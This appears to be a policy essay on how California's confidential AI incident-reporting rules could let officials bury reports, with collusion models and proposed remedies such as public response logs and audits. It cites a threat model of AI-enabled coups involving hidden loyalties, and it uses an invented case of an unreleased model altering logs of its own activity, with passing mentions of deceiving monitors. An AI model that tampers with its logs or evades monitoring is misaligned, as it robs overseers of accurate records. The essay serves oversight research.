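At NASA's aviation system and the Patient Safety Organizations, the staff's main job is to study the reports and send back lessons, which was not the case at the chemical, device and car regulators. At the EPA, a routine task stopped when one person retired. Cal OES is more like the EPA because its main work is responding to disasters. New York's DIGIT is a dedicated AI office, which should help once it has enough staff.

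A pilot or nurse who is protected from punishment usually has little to gain from hiding a dangerous mistake, but a manufacturer with the same protection may still want to hide a danger that threatens its sales. So the aviation evidence supports protecting AI companies' employees when they report problems, and gives much weaker support for keeping the companies' own filings secret.

AI has the advantage of fewer reports, at least for now. The FDA received 481,000 summary reports in 2017 alone, while Cal OES may not yet have received any AI incident reports. A small office can read a handful of reports carefully, but if legislators widen the definition of an incident, it could need the kind of screening that failed at NHTSA.

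The lack of expertise is more worrying. NHTSA's staff misread the evidence because they didn't understand when air bags were supposed to inflate, which is fairly settled engineering. An official at Cal OES may have to judge whether a model that altered its own logs is dangerous, a question on which leading researchers disagree. That official could easily make an honest mistake like the panel's in 2007. If the official left no written reasons, nobody could later tell whether the decision was an honest mistake or a favour to the developer.

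AI reports may also contain more dangerous information than a count of stapler malfunctions, which is a valid reason to keep parts of them secret for longer. That reason doesn't apply to how many reports an agency received or when it read them.

These cases show that years of inaction can happen without any bargain. They are known only because they were exposed, so they can't show how often regulators bury reports. They also don't prove that collusion is rare, since officials who had colluded would have tried harder to hide it.

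The people who exposed them also had advantages that an outsider investigating AI may lack. The EPA scientists had colleagues who shared their concerns and a group that supported whistleblowers. The surgeon had seen the stapler fail and could ask other surgeons. The Meltons had a claim that let their lawyer demand GM's documents. If a model misbehaves only inside the company that built it, there may be no outside witness and no one with grounds to sue, so exposing the problem would fall to the company's employees and any officials who have read the file.

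## When does secrecy make collusion worthwhile, and can outsiders detect it?

Officials who have read an alarming report can expose it, so their silence is valuable to the developer. Since the 1980s, economists have used simple models to work out when a company can profitably buy a regulator's silence. Secrecy makes such a bargain more tempting, mainly because exposure is unlikely. It also makes the bargain hard for outsiders to detect, because an honest agency under the same rules would look much the same to them.

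### How could a regulator come to sell its silence?

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled a hierarchy with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner can't see whether the worker's job is easy or hard, but the supervisor sometimes can. A worker with an easy job may bribe the supervisor to keep quiet, and then work less for the same pay.

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, applied the idea to a monopoly, the agency that regulates it, and Congress. They worked through the steps in an earlier version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988):

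1. The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress doesn't. A company with low costs can claim that they are high and keep the difference as extra profit.
2. The agency looks into the company's costs. Sometimes it finds proof of the true figure, and sometimes it finds nothing.
3. The company learns what the agency found, and can offer officials a favour for hiding it.
4. The agency reports to Congress. It can hand over its proof or say that it found nothing, but it can't forge proof that it doesn't have.

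The company would pay for silence only when its costs are low and the agency can prove it. If its costs really are high, it has no extra profit to protect and so no reason to pay officials.

Congress can't see the deal, but it knows officials might be tempted. It can pay the agency at least as much for handing over proof as the company could offer for hiding it. It can also reduce the extra profit, so the company has less reason to offer a bribe. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress does both, and no bribe is paid. But the possibility of collusion still does some harm, because the rewards cost money and the company has a weaker incentive to cut its costs.

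In the AI version, the public takes the place of Congress, and the danger of the company's models takes the place of its costs. The public can't see what an unreleased model does inside the company. An agency sometimes receives evidence in an incident report, and the developer gains if the agency files the report without disclosing it.

### When does silence pay?

Suppose the developer gains G if the report has no consequences. It would pay up to G for that, but only a share k of the money would reach officials as something they value. Officials can therefore get at most kG for their silence.

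Officials who keep quiet give up any reward for disclosing the report, s. They also run a risk. If the chance of exposure is p and the penalty is F, silence costs them pF on average. Keeping quiet therefore pays when

*kG > s + pF*

Laffont and Tirole compare only the favour with the reward. They treat the risk of legal sanctions as one reason favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so k includes that risk. Separating the chance of exposure and the penalty from k makes the effect of secrecy easier to see.

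As a hypothetical example, let G be 100, k be 0.1, s be zero and F be 50. A k of 0.1 means the developer has to spend ten dollars to give an official a benefit worth one dollar, so the official can get at most 10. The expected penalty is 1 if the chance of exposure is 2%, and 12.5 if the chance is 25%. It reaches 10 at a 20% chance, so silence is worthwhile only below that.

Laffont and Tirole consider bribes possible but uncommon, and list subtler favours, such as a future job, a friendship, or a company's restraint in criticising the agency in public. A company can also help elected politicians who have influence over the agency. Laffont and Tirole quote a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers could hurt their chances of a second career in industry by controlling contractors too firmly.

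An official who is promised a job can't sue if the company breaks the promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a company can overcome this weakness by openly hiring officials who were friendly to it, because other officials will notice that friendly officials get jobs. A company has to hide a bribe, so a bribe does little to show other officials that the company rewards favors.

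Confidential reporting would help such a company because the public could see that an analyst had left Cal OES for a developer, but not which of the developer's reports the analyst had handled. The analyst's former colleagues might know both. Most such moves are probably innocent, and banning them would make it harder for the agency to recruit.

### What does secrecy change?

Secrecy mostly lowers p, the chance of exposure. Suppose each person who knows about a buried report has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If two people know, the chance of exposure is about 2%. It reaches the break-even point of 20% once 23 people know.

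The bargain would fail much sooner, because the developer has to make silence worthwhile for everyone who knows. If each person faces the same penalty of 50, four people would need favours worth about 8 in total, and five would need about 12, more than the 10 available. A need-to-know rule that limits a file to two or three people could therefore keep the bargain workable. The calculation is crude, because colleagues may share the same fears or loyalties, and an official who never opens the file needs no favours.

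Secrecy probably also lowers s, because officials seldom get public credit for acting on a confidential report. If the chance of exposure stayed at 2%, the reward would have to reach 9 to make disclosure as attractive as silence.

The effect on G is less clear. Where the law already keeps a report from the public, the developer would pay only to stop the agency from acting on the report or forwarding it. Cal OES can't order a developer to switch off a model, so its silence may not be worth much to the developer at present.

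That would change if California adopted the emergency shutdown power it has recommended. An agency with that power could do more about a dangerous model, but a developer would also have more reason to buy its silence. If G rose from 100 to 1,000 and k stayed the same, officials could get 100, twice the penalty, so even certain exposure wouldn't deter them. In practice k would probably fall, because a developer could hardly give officials ten times as much without anyone noticing. Still, the stronger an agency's powers, the more important it is to check how it uses them.

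A developer that wants to hide an incident may also find it simpler to file nothing. It would risk a penalty under SB 53, but Cal OES would probably never find out. Collusion makes more sense for a developer that files a report to stay within the law because it expects an employee to disclose the incident.

### What does the model leave out?

Some officials sincerely believe that silence serves the country. Suppose an intelligence official thinks that publicizing a model's weakness would help China. The developer offers nothing, so kG is zero and the official should disclose the report under the condition above, but keeps quiet anyway. The condition could account for this by adding the value the official places on silence to the left-hand side. If that value is 15, the official stays silent even with a 25% chance of exposure and no favour. A shared belief that silence is right isn't collusion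 by itself. Conscience can also discourage collusion, and many officials would refuse any favour.

A lazy or overworked regulator can produce a similar result. In *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017), a company gives its regulator free information that is less accurate than what the regulator could find out itself. The regulator passes it on to save effort, and the company profits. Nobody exchanges favours, because their interests happen to coincide. An agency that relies on AI developers' own summaries of their risks is in much the same position.

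Officials can also agree not to look for evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who is paid in advance to stop monitoring, so there is no evidence to hide. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is cheap and likely to find evidence. Reading an internal-use risk summary costs little, but finding out whether the model is dangerous is expensive. Since SB 53 doesn't explicitly require anyone to review the summaries, officials who agreed not to read them might not breach any duty in the Act.

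The assumption about hard evidence also fits AI badly. Proof of a company's costs establishes what those costs are, but experts may still disagree about how dangerous a model is after reading an incident report. Colluding officials could therefore write a memo concluding that the risk was low, without hiding the report, and the memo would be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they admit is a simplification. They suggest that the "agency" in the model could stand for a regulator together with the members of the committee that oversees it. If a committee chair belonged to the governor's party and wanted the matter kept quiet, sending the report to that committee would hardly raise the chance of exposure.

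In another version of the model, environmentalists who want the company to produce less also gain from a poorly informed Congress. The company and the environmentalists disagree about almost everything else, but here their pressures on the agency add up. Similarly, a developer protecting its sales and a military customer protecting a secret capability could both prefer a poorly informed public.

Models like these can make corrupt regulators seem more common than they are. The Tobin Project's *Conclusion* to the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* finds that people have often greatly exaggerated past cases of capture and overlooked the defences against it, including courts, the press and public comment on new rules. The warning is fair, but most of those defences need information, since newspapers can't cover a report they have never heard of and judges can't review a decision unless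 someone challenges it.

### What can outsiders infer from silence?

People usually have good reason to distrust a company that won't answer questions about its product. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently that year.

Suppose five developers have models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test. Each can publish its score, which anyone can check. If they all keep quiet, buyers assume that each model scores the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The other three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and everyone can infer that its score is the lowest.

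According to Duke University's lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025), the argument holds only if the seller always has the information, buyers know that it does, and disclosure costs nothing. Otherwise, a silent seller may have no news, or news that isn't good enough to be worth the cost of publishing.

Now suppose the law forbids all five developers to publish their scores. They all stay silent, so buyers learn nothing about any of them. Similarly, an agency that can't release its files stays silent whether it dealt with every warning properly or buried them.

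State law still allows Cal OES to publish a count of the reports it received and what it did about them, so it is reasonable to be a little suspicious if it doesn't. But it may have received no reports, or it may worry that any detail would identify a developer. Outsiders also couldn't check a general assurance that it had dealt with every report.

Developers have less excuse for silence than Cal OES does, because nothing in SB 53 stops a company from saying how many incident reports it has filed. A company that filed none could easily say so, and Cal OES would know if it was lying. A company's refusal to answer is therefore better evidence that a report exists than the agency's silence is. It isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since a company may have filed a report because it took the rules seriously.

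### Deep and shallow secrets

An outsider who knows that a document exists can at least ask for it. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) distinguishes secrets that the public knows exist from those it doesn't. An agency's photographs are a shallow secret if the public knows the agency is withholding them but not what they show, and a deep secret if the public has no idea that the agency has any photographs.

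The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen adapted it to government. He treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out. People can challenge a shallow secret in court or in the legislature, but not a deep one, because they don't know it exists.

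AI incident reports fall in between. Anyone can learn from SB 53 that developers have to file them, but not whether a particular report exists. An aggregated report makes an incident a shallower secret by revealing, perhaps a year later, that it happened. If officials ignored the incident, their inaction remains a deep secret, because the aggregated report doesn't have to mention how officials responded.

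The NSA's warning in December 2026 turned the weaknesses that AI models had found in cryptography from a deep secret into a shallow one. Journalists could then at least ask when officials had found out.

Pozen argues that governments have many good reasons for shallow secrets and far fewer for deep ones. A deep secret can suggest bad faith because its keeper has hidden even its existence. That inference is weaker for AI reports because much of the depth of their secrecy comes from a statute that applies to every report, so it reveals little about the motives of the officials who hold the reports.

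### How much would a reassuring aggregated report prove?

Suppose Cal OES's first aggregated report describes no serious problem. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this should reassure a reader. The numbers below are illustrative.

Before reading the report, the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that no serious incidents occurred, a 30% chance that some occurred and the agency handled them, and a 10% chance that the agency buried them. If no serious incidents occurred, the agency would write a reassuring report 90% of the time. If it handled some, it would probably mention some of them, so the chance of a reassuring report falls to 70%. If it buried them, it would want to look calm, so the chance is again 90%.

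To update, the reader multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of a reassuring report. This gives 0.54, 0.21 and 0.09, which sum to 0.84. The new probability that the agency buried incidents is 0.09 divided by 0.84, or about 11%, which is very slightly higher than before the reassuring report.

Now suppose the report must also include records of what the agency did about each incident, such as the date it opened the file and the action it took. An agency that had buried an incident would struggle to look reassuring without forging records. If its chance of looking reassuring falls to 20%, the probability of burial drops to about 3%.

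| What happened | Before the report | After a reassuring report | After a reassuring report with records of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incidents | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| Incidents that the agency handled | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| Incidents that the agency buried | 10% | 11% | 3% |

The result doesn't depend much on the reader's initial suspicion. A reader who initially puts the chance of burial at 50%, and splits the rest between the other two possibilities in the same proportion, ends at 52% after an ordinary reassuring report and at 19% with records of action.

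Records of action would also make a bad report more useful. If the report with records failed to reassure, the chance that the agency was burying incidents would rise from 10% to about 35%, probably enough to justify a hearing. Without records, a worrying report would lower that chance to about 6%, because an agency that was burying incidents would seldom write such a report.

The small number of developers makes ordinary reports even less informative. An honest agency that wants to keep them anonymous will leave out most details, so its report will look more like one from an agency with something to hide. If an agency that had handled serious incidents wrote a reassuring report 90% of the time, instead of 70%, all three figures would be the same, and the reader's estimate of the chance of burial would stay at 10%.

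### Could collusion lead to something worse?

Hiding a safety report might help someone gain far more than a few months of sales. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. It describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with hidden loyalties. A few people could keep exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design.

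They say little about collusion between developers and officials. In most of their scenarios, an executive, a head of state or a group of military officers seizes power without a bargain between the company and the government. They come closest in a few footnotes, where they point out that a developer is more likely to sabotage its rivals if the government supports it, and that senior officials could in effect become the executives of a government-controlled AI project.

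Their argument still matters for the collusion condition. If silence helped people take over a government, G would be enormous. The penalty might also disappear, because those people would control the prosecutors. And AI could replace many of the employees who might speak out, leaving fewer people for the plotters to keep quiet.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about their models' capabilities and uses as widely as security allows. Information too sensitive to publish would still go to many of the company's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and independent experts. Auditors would check that any redactions were justified. California's rules for internal-use risk summaries are much narrower, since they give legislators no right to see them.

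The most obvious objection to the paper is that it relies on companies and governments to restrain each other. For example, it recommends contracts that let either side veto a dangerous project, but a veto is useless if both sides want the project to go ahead. Sharing information with opposition legislators and auditors partly answers this objection, because they are less likely to be part of the collusion.

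Sharing secrets widely also makes them easier to steal. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this risk for military and hacking capabilities, and would limit who can use them. But a legislator can learn that a company has a powerful hacking model without getting access to it, so the risk of theft is a stronger argument against sharing the capabilities than against sharing reports about them.

A determined leader could also remove the safeguards. The paper acknowledges this but argues that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. This is plausible for a lone opportunist, but less convincing if the leader and the developer are already working together, because they could weaken the safeguards in private before anyone knew to resist.

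Finally, the scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the paper makes no claim about how many people would attempt a coup. A later forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model makes one of these scenarios, hacking military AI systems, worth particular attention. That scenario also requires armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. An official burying a report to protect a future job is a much more ordinary danger and doesn't require advanced AI.

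## What would expose inaction without publishing dangerous details?

An agency can keep a report's contents secret and still tell the public that the report exists, when it arrived and what officials did about it. Burying a report is a failure in how officials handle it, so outsiders could detect the failure from these facts alone, as long as the facts were complete and true.

### Which reasons for secrecy also cover the handling?

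Dangerous technical detail is the best reason to withhold a report's contents, but it is seldom a reason to withhold how the report was handled. Knowing that Cal OES received a report in March and gave it to an engineer in April would not help anyone get a model past its monitors. The exception is a report whose subject alone would help attackers. If the NSA had announced in July 2026 that an AI company had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, attackers would have known where to start looking. An announcement that left out the subject would have helped them very little.

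Trade secret protection doesn't cover an agency's own conduct. Developers would mostly fear embarrassment. Because few companies train frontier models, readers might guess which one had filed a report, and customers might leave it for a rival that had reported less. An agency could reduce this risk by giving only the month of each report and waiting a few months to publish.

Disclosing that a report was filed carries little risk for internal-use risk summaries, because every large frontier developer has to file them. Cal OES could name each company and say when its last summary arrived and whether anyone had read it. Readers would learn nothing about the company except whether it was filing on time.

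An open investigation is a better reason to keep the handling of a report secret. The developer knows that it filed a report, but not that Cal OES has sent the report to the Attorney General, and it might destroy evidence if it found out. That risk justifies delaying disclosure, but someone outside the agency should have to approve a long delay. Otherwise, officials could withhold the information for years by claiming an investigation that doesn't exist.

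Protecting an employee's identity can justify keeping individual cases secret permanently. If only three people knew that a model had altered its logs, and the agency announced that it had received an employee report that month, the company's managers would have a short list of suspects. An agency should publish only a yearly total of employee reports and let an auditor check how it handled each one.

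### A public log of reports and responses

Suppose the portal numbered each incident report in sequence and recorded the date. The agency would then have 90 days to enter a response in a public log, such as a request to the developer for details, a referral to another office, or a decision to close the file. If it entered nothing, the log would automatically mark the report overdue.

California already keeps a similar public record of the reports that state agencies owe the Legislature. A state website lists the date each report is due and the date the agency filed it. One entry, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows that a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, is due on January 1, 2027. The filing date is blank, and anyone will be able to see if the agency misses the deadline.

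A log also has to record decisions to do nothing. Federal chemical law contains a similar duty. When the EPA has information suggesting that a chemical may pose a significant risk of serious or widespread harm, it has 180 days to start acting or to publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable. But the 180 days start only if the EPA considers the evidence strong enough, so the deadline never applies to a warning that officials ignore. To avoid this problem, an AI log should count the days from when a report arrives.

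Officials could make a log useless by writing "reviewed, no action needed" beside every report. The law could require them to choose a more specific reason, such as that the developer had fixed the fault, and to keep a written assessment in the confidential file. The public still couldn't tell whether the reason was true.

Officials could also keep a report from reaching the log by telling the developer informally that an event wasn't reportable. Agencies should log requests for such advice too, although a private phone call that both sides wanted to hide would still go unrecorded.

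Once a developer has filed a report, it is easier to stop officials from tampering with the record. The portal could automatically send the State Auditor a copy of each receipt with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash wouldn't reveal the report's contents, but changing even one word would produce a different hash. If an official deleted or rewrote the report, the auditor could find the mismatch.

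The log would cost little to run, but somebody has to do the reviews. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 warned that governments may struggle to find the resources to monitor incident reports (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). Overdue entries would at least show legislators that the office needed more staff.

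A more serious drawback is that developers might report less if every report added to a public count. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports. That protection might offset the disincentive to report.

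The brief also says OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. A public log in Brussels would let outsiders see when the notice arrived and what the AI Office did next.

Cal OES could probably start a log without a new law, since SB 53's exemption doesn't mention the agency's own records.

### Automatic copies for legislators of both parties

A committee chair from the governor's party may never ask for a report. A law could instead require the agency to send every incident report and internal-use risk summary to the chair and the senior minority member of one committee in each chamber. A developer colluding with the governor would then also need the governor's opponents to stay silent, even though they would gain politically from speaking out.

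Secrecy can still stop briefed legislators from speaking. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He told the vice president in a handwritten letter that he could not fully evaluate it because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times more than two years later.

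Legislators would therefore need a technical adviser with permission to read the reports. They would also need a lawful way to object in public, even if they could say only that the agency had received a serious warning and hadn't dealt with it. Without that, officials could make the opposition share the blame for a buried report simply by showing it to them in confidence.

The main drawback is a greater risk of leaks and theft, which a secure reading room would reduce. Minority members might also present routine reports as scandals. And the remedy fails if both parties want silence, as they might in a state where the developer employs many people and donates to both.

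### Auditors and outside reviewers

The California State Auditor can already examine Cal OES's files, but legislators must first order an audit. A law could require an audit every year, and the auditor could check every file as long as there are few reports.

The governor chooses the State Auditor from three candidates that a legislative committee nominates, but only the Legislature can remove the auditor, so the office is fairly hard for a governor to control. An auditor can easily see that a file contains no assessment, but might not have the expertise to recognize a convincing sham written by colluding officials. The auditor would need to hire specialists, which costs money and gives more people access to dangerous material. A yearly audit could also miss a new report for many months.

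An outside reviewer could read the full text of a redacted document and judge whether each redaction was necessary. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR showed that a reviewer can publish a critical opinion without revealing the withheld evidence.

A federal panel hears appeals over classified documents. Since it began work in the 1990s, it has fully or partly released most of the documents it has ruled on. This suggests that agencies' first decisions are often too cautious, though it doesn't show that most secrets are unjustified, because people tend to appeal the more doubtful cases. The panel overrules agencies even though its members come from the same government that classifies the documents.

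Outside reviewers are most useful when a developer uses redactions to hide bad news. The state should appoint them, because a developer could choose and pay someone friendly. They would do little to stop officials from ignoring a properly redacted report unless they also checked the agency's response.

### Lists of withheld documents

In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), law professor Robert Vaughn wanted federal evaluations of how agencies managed their staff, but the government refused to release any. The appeals court in Washington noted that only the government knew what the documents contained, so neither Vaughn nor a judge could test its arguments. The court required an index that matched each withheld passage to an exemption from disclosure and explained why the exemption applied. Judges can use such an index to decide which documents to read in private.

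California gives requesters less help. In *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the state's supreme court held that an agency answering a records request doesn't have to list the documents it withholds. A judge might order a list in a lawsuit, but there would be little to check, because under SB 53's blanket exemption the agency could correctly label every entry an exempt incident report.

Without narrowing the exemption, the Legislature could require Cal OES to give requesters a list showing how many reports it holds and their dates. But a requester might have to sue to enforce this requirement, and courts usually accept officials' sworn statements about what they found unless there is evidence of bad faith. Colluding officials could leave a report off the list and hope that nobody had independent evidence of it. A public log would provide much of the same information sooner, without a lawsuit.

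### Confidentiality that expires

The Lautenberg Act, which reformed federal chemical law in 2016, requires companies to justify most claims of confidentiality when they make them and requires the EPA to review a share of the claims. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, so the first were due to expire in June 2026. Some information, including details of manufacturing processes, is exempt from automatic expiry.

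According to BillTrack50's *NY S09777* (2026), a New York bill would shorten Freedom of Information Law exemptions to at most three years for records that companies submit to state agencies. To extend an exemption for another three years, a company would have to apply before it expires and prove that the extension is deserved. Five Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to the Senate's rules committee in June. The bill might not affect AI incident reports, because the RAISE Act exempts them as a class, without requiring developers to apply.

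*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, proposes a similar principle for AI. Officials should justify secrecy by identifying a specific risk, and someone should review the decision later.

The expiry of confidentiality after three years comes too late to prevent most harm, because a developer may have withdrawn the model long before then. Expiry could still deter collusion by raising the chance of exposure. An official who buried a report in 2027 in return for a job would have to expect journalists to read it in 2030, when the official might be working for the developer.

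If secrecy had a time limit, a colluding developer would apply to renew it and the friendly agency would agree. An outside reviewer should therefore decide on renewals. The reviewer would need to extend protection for some passages, because a method of deceiving monitors may also work on a model's successors. This review would be the main burden, though a modest one while there are few reports.

### Protection for agency staff who object

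An analyst at Cal OES can already take a buried report to the State Auditor. The Legislature could make other disclosures safer by stating that the confidentiality rules cover a report's contents but not how officials handled it. The analyst could then tell any legislator or journalist that a serious report had sat unopened since March.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees have a less confrontational way to object to a safety decision. They can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of colleagues examines and managers must answer in writing. They can also ask the agency to publish the file. At Cal OES, a similar process would give auditors a dated record of any objection, even one that managers rejected.

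Both measures work only if someone is willing to object, and colluding officials could restrict the file to people they trust. Staff could also reveal dangerous details by accident, or raise false alarms about merely debatable decisions. These risks seem small because neither measure lets staff disclose the report itself.

### Does it help to divide oversight between agencies?

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, argues that separating regulators can help prevent collusion. It builds on an earlier model in which a monopoly pays its regulator to hide evidence of the monopoly's true costs, but gives the company two pieces of private information instead of one.

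If a single regulator finds both pieces of evidence, it knows how much the company stands to lose and can choose which piece to hide. If two regulators each investigate one piece, neither knows what the other has found. Each can hide only its own evidence and has to guess how much hiding it is worth to the company. They can therefore extract only smaller favours, so the government can spend less to keep them honest.

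The invented numbers from the collusion condition can illustrate a simplified AI version. In the earlier example, silence was worth 100 to the developer and at most 10 to an official, who needed a reward of 9 to disclose the report instead. Now suppose silence helps the developer only if two offices both keep quiet, and officials at each think there is an even chance that the other office will disclose evidence. Silence at one office is then worth 50 to the developer on average. An official there can expect at most 5 for staying silent, so with the same expected penalty of 1, a reward of 4 is enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

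The argument assumes that the two offices don't coordinate. If the same governor appoints both directors, the developer has to persuade only one person to make a report disappear. In California, Cal OES receives the incident reports and the Government Operations Agency is setting up the rules for outside verifiers, but the governor appoints the heads of both. Dividing the work between them would offer little protection against a bargain with the governor. Involving the separately elected Attorney General would offer more, though the governor and Attorney General may still share a party and donors.

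A new agency wouldn't necessarily be independent either. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), from the Attorney General of California, summarises a proposed ballot measure to create an AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. The commission would have more expertise than a disaster agency, but its independence would depend heavily on who appointed its members and who could dismiss them.

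Dividing information can also hide a problem. If one office sees the incident reports and another sees the internal-use risk summaries, neither may see cause for alarm. Illinois avoids this for incident reports by sending them in full to two offices. Each office then knows what the other received, which removes the uncertainty in Laffont and Martimort's argument, but the developer still has to silence both.

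### What would California's current proposals change?

California may soon rewrite SB 53. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But most of the proposals would give agencies more information, and few would reveal what the agencies do with it.

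Newsom's September order, in the text that the State of California published, asked for advice on at least four changes:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits
- having such organisations verify the safety documents that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
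- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents

The wider definition would deal with the gap that let OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face go unreported in California. Verification would make it harder for a developer to mislead officials. None of the four would require officials to account for their response.

The California Governor's plans of November 18 would go further in regulating companies. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement promises transparency about the dangers of that research, but doesn't mention disclosing how agencies handle incident reports. A shutdown power would make officials' silence more valuable, so officials should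 have to record decisions not to use it.

The embedded verifiers could help expose inaction if they had a small additional duty to tell the Attorney General when nobody from the state had followed up on a company's incident report. They would know that the company had reported the incident and might know whether anyone had followed up. Burying a report would then require the verifiers to stay silent too.

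Such verifiers are not yet compulsory. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, makes the verification scheme voluntary, and that another law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors from 2029 but doesn't require developers to hire one. New California laws usually take effect the following January, and a bill that must take effect sooner generally needs a two-thirds vote. Cal OES could therefore start a log voluntarily well before a new law could require one.

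In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues call for better ways to evaluate models and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Both would help officials understand a report. The study also discusses triage, which is more relevant to inaction because a triage system can record who read each report and how urgent they thought it was. That record would expose neglect only if someone outside the agency could see it.

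In its August proposal, which also concerns companies, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

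Monitoring could greatly affect reporting, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. But monitoring wouldn't show whether Cal OES had read the report. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle to afford the new safeguards. That is a fair reason to question OpenAI's motives, but the proposal could still be good.

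OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes a little further by calling for stronger public institutions and support for independent assessments. These would give the government more expertise, which could reduce neglect but wouldn't make it visible.

Among these proposals, GovAI's brief comes closest to dealing with inaction. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, follow-up to make sure developers carry out their plans to fix failures, and sharing the lessons across the industry. If an agency had to order an investigation or check a repair, the investigator or the developer could notice if it didn't, but the public would need a log to notice.

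### The San Francisco report again

A public log and a compulsory yearly audit are the strongest of these remedies. Neither depends on someone already suspecting a problem, and the auditor can check whether the log's entries are true.

Return to the invented company in San Francisco, whose unreleased model altered the logs of its own activity. The company files its report on March 16. The portal gives it the number 3 and sends a receipt to the State Auditor before any official has opened the file. Cal OES has until June 14 to enter a response. In July the public log looks like this:

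| Report | Received | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | Asked the developer for details; closed in March after the developer fixed the fault |
| 2 | February | Withheld until September because of an investigation, with the State Auditor's approval |
| 3 | March | None; overdue since June 14 |

The reporter who heard a rumour that summer now knows that a report exists and can ask why Cal OES hasn't answered report 3. Any legislator can ask the same question. They still don't know which company filed the report or what its model did. If Cal OES had quietly made the company repair its monitoring, the log would show it, and the agency would get some credit for acting.

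Suppose instead that an official is colluding with the company. The official enters "closed, low risk" in May, and the log looks normal. That autumn the auditor opens all three files. The third contains half a page of reassurance and no questions to the company. The auditor publishes the finding that staff closed one of three reports without a technical assessment, and sends the file to the Attorney General.

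A better-prepared official would have written a longer memo, and the auditor's specialist might have disagreed with it but been unable to show that it was dishonest. The official would still have had to invent a technical argument that could withstand an expert's review, and the memo would remain on file under the official's name.

Neither remedy would help if the company had decided in early March that the episode wasn't a critical safety incident, because there would be no third report to log or audit.
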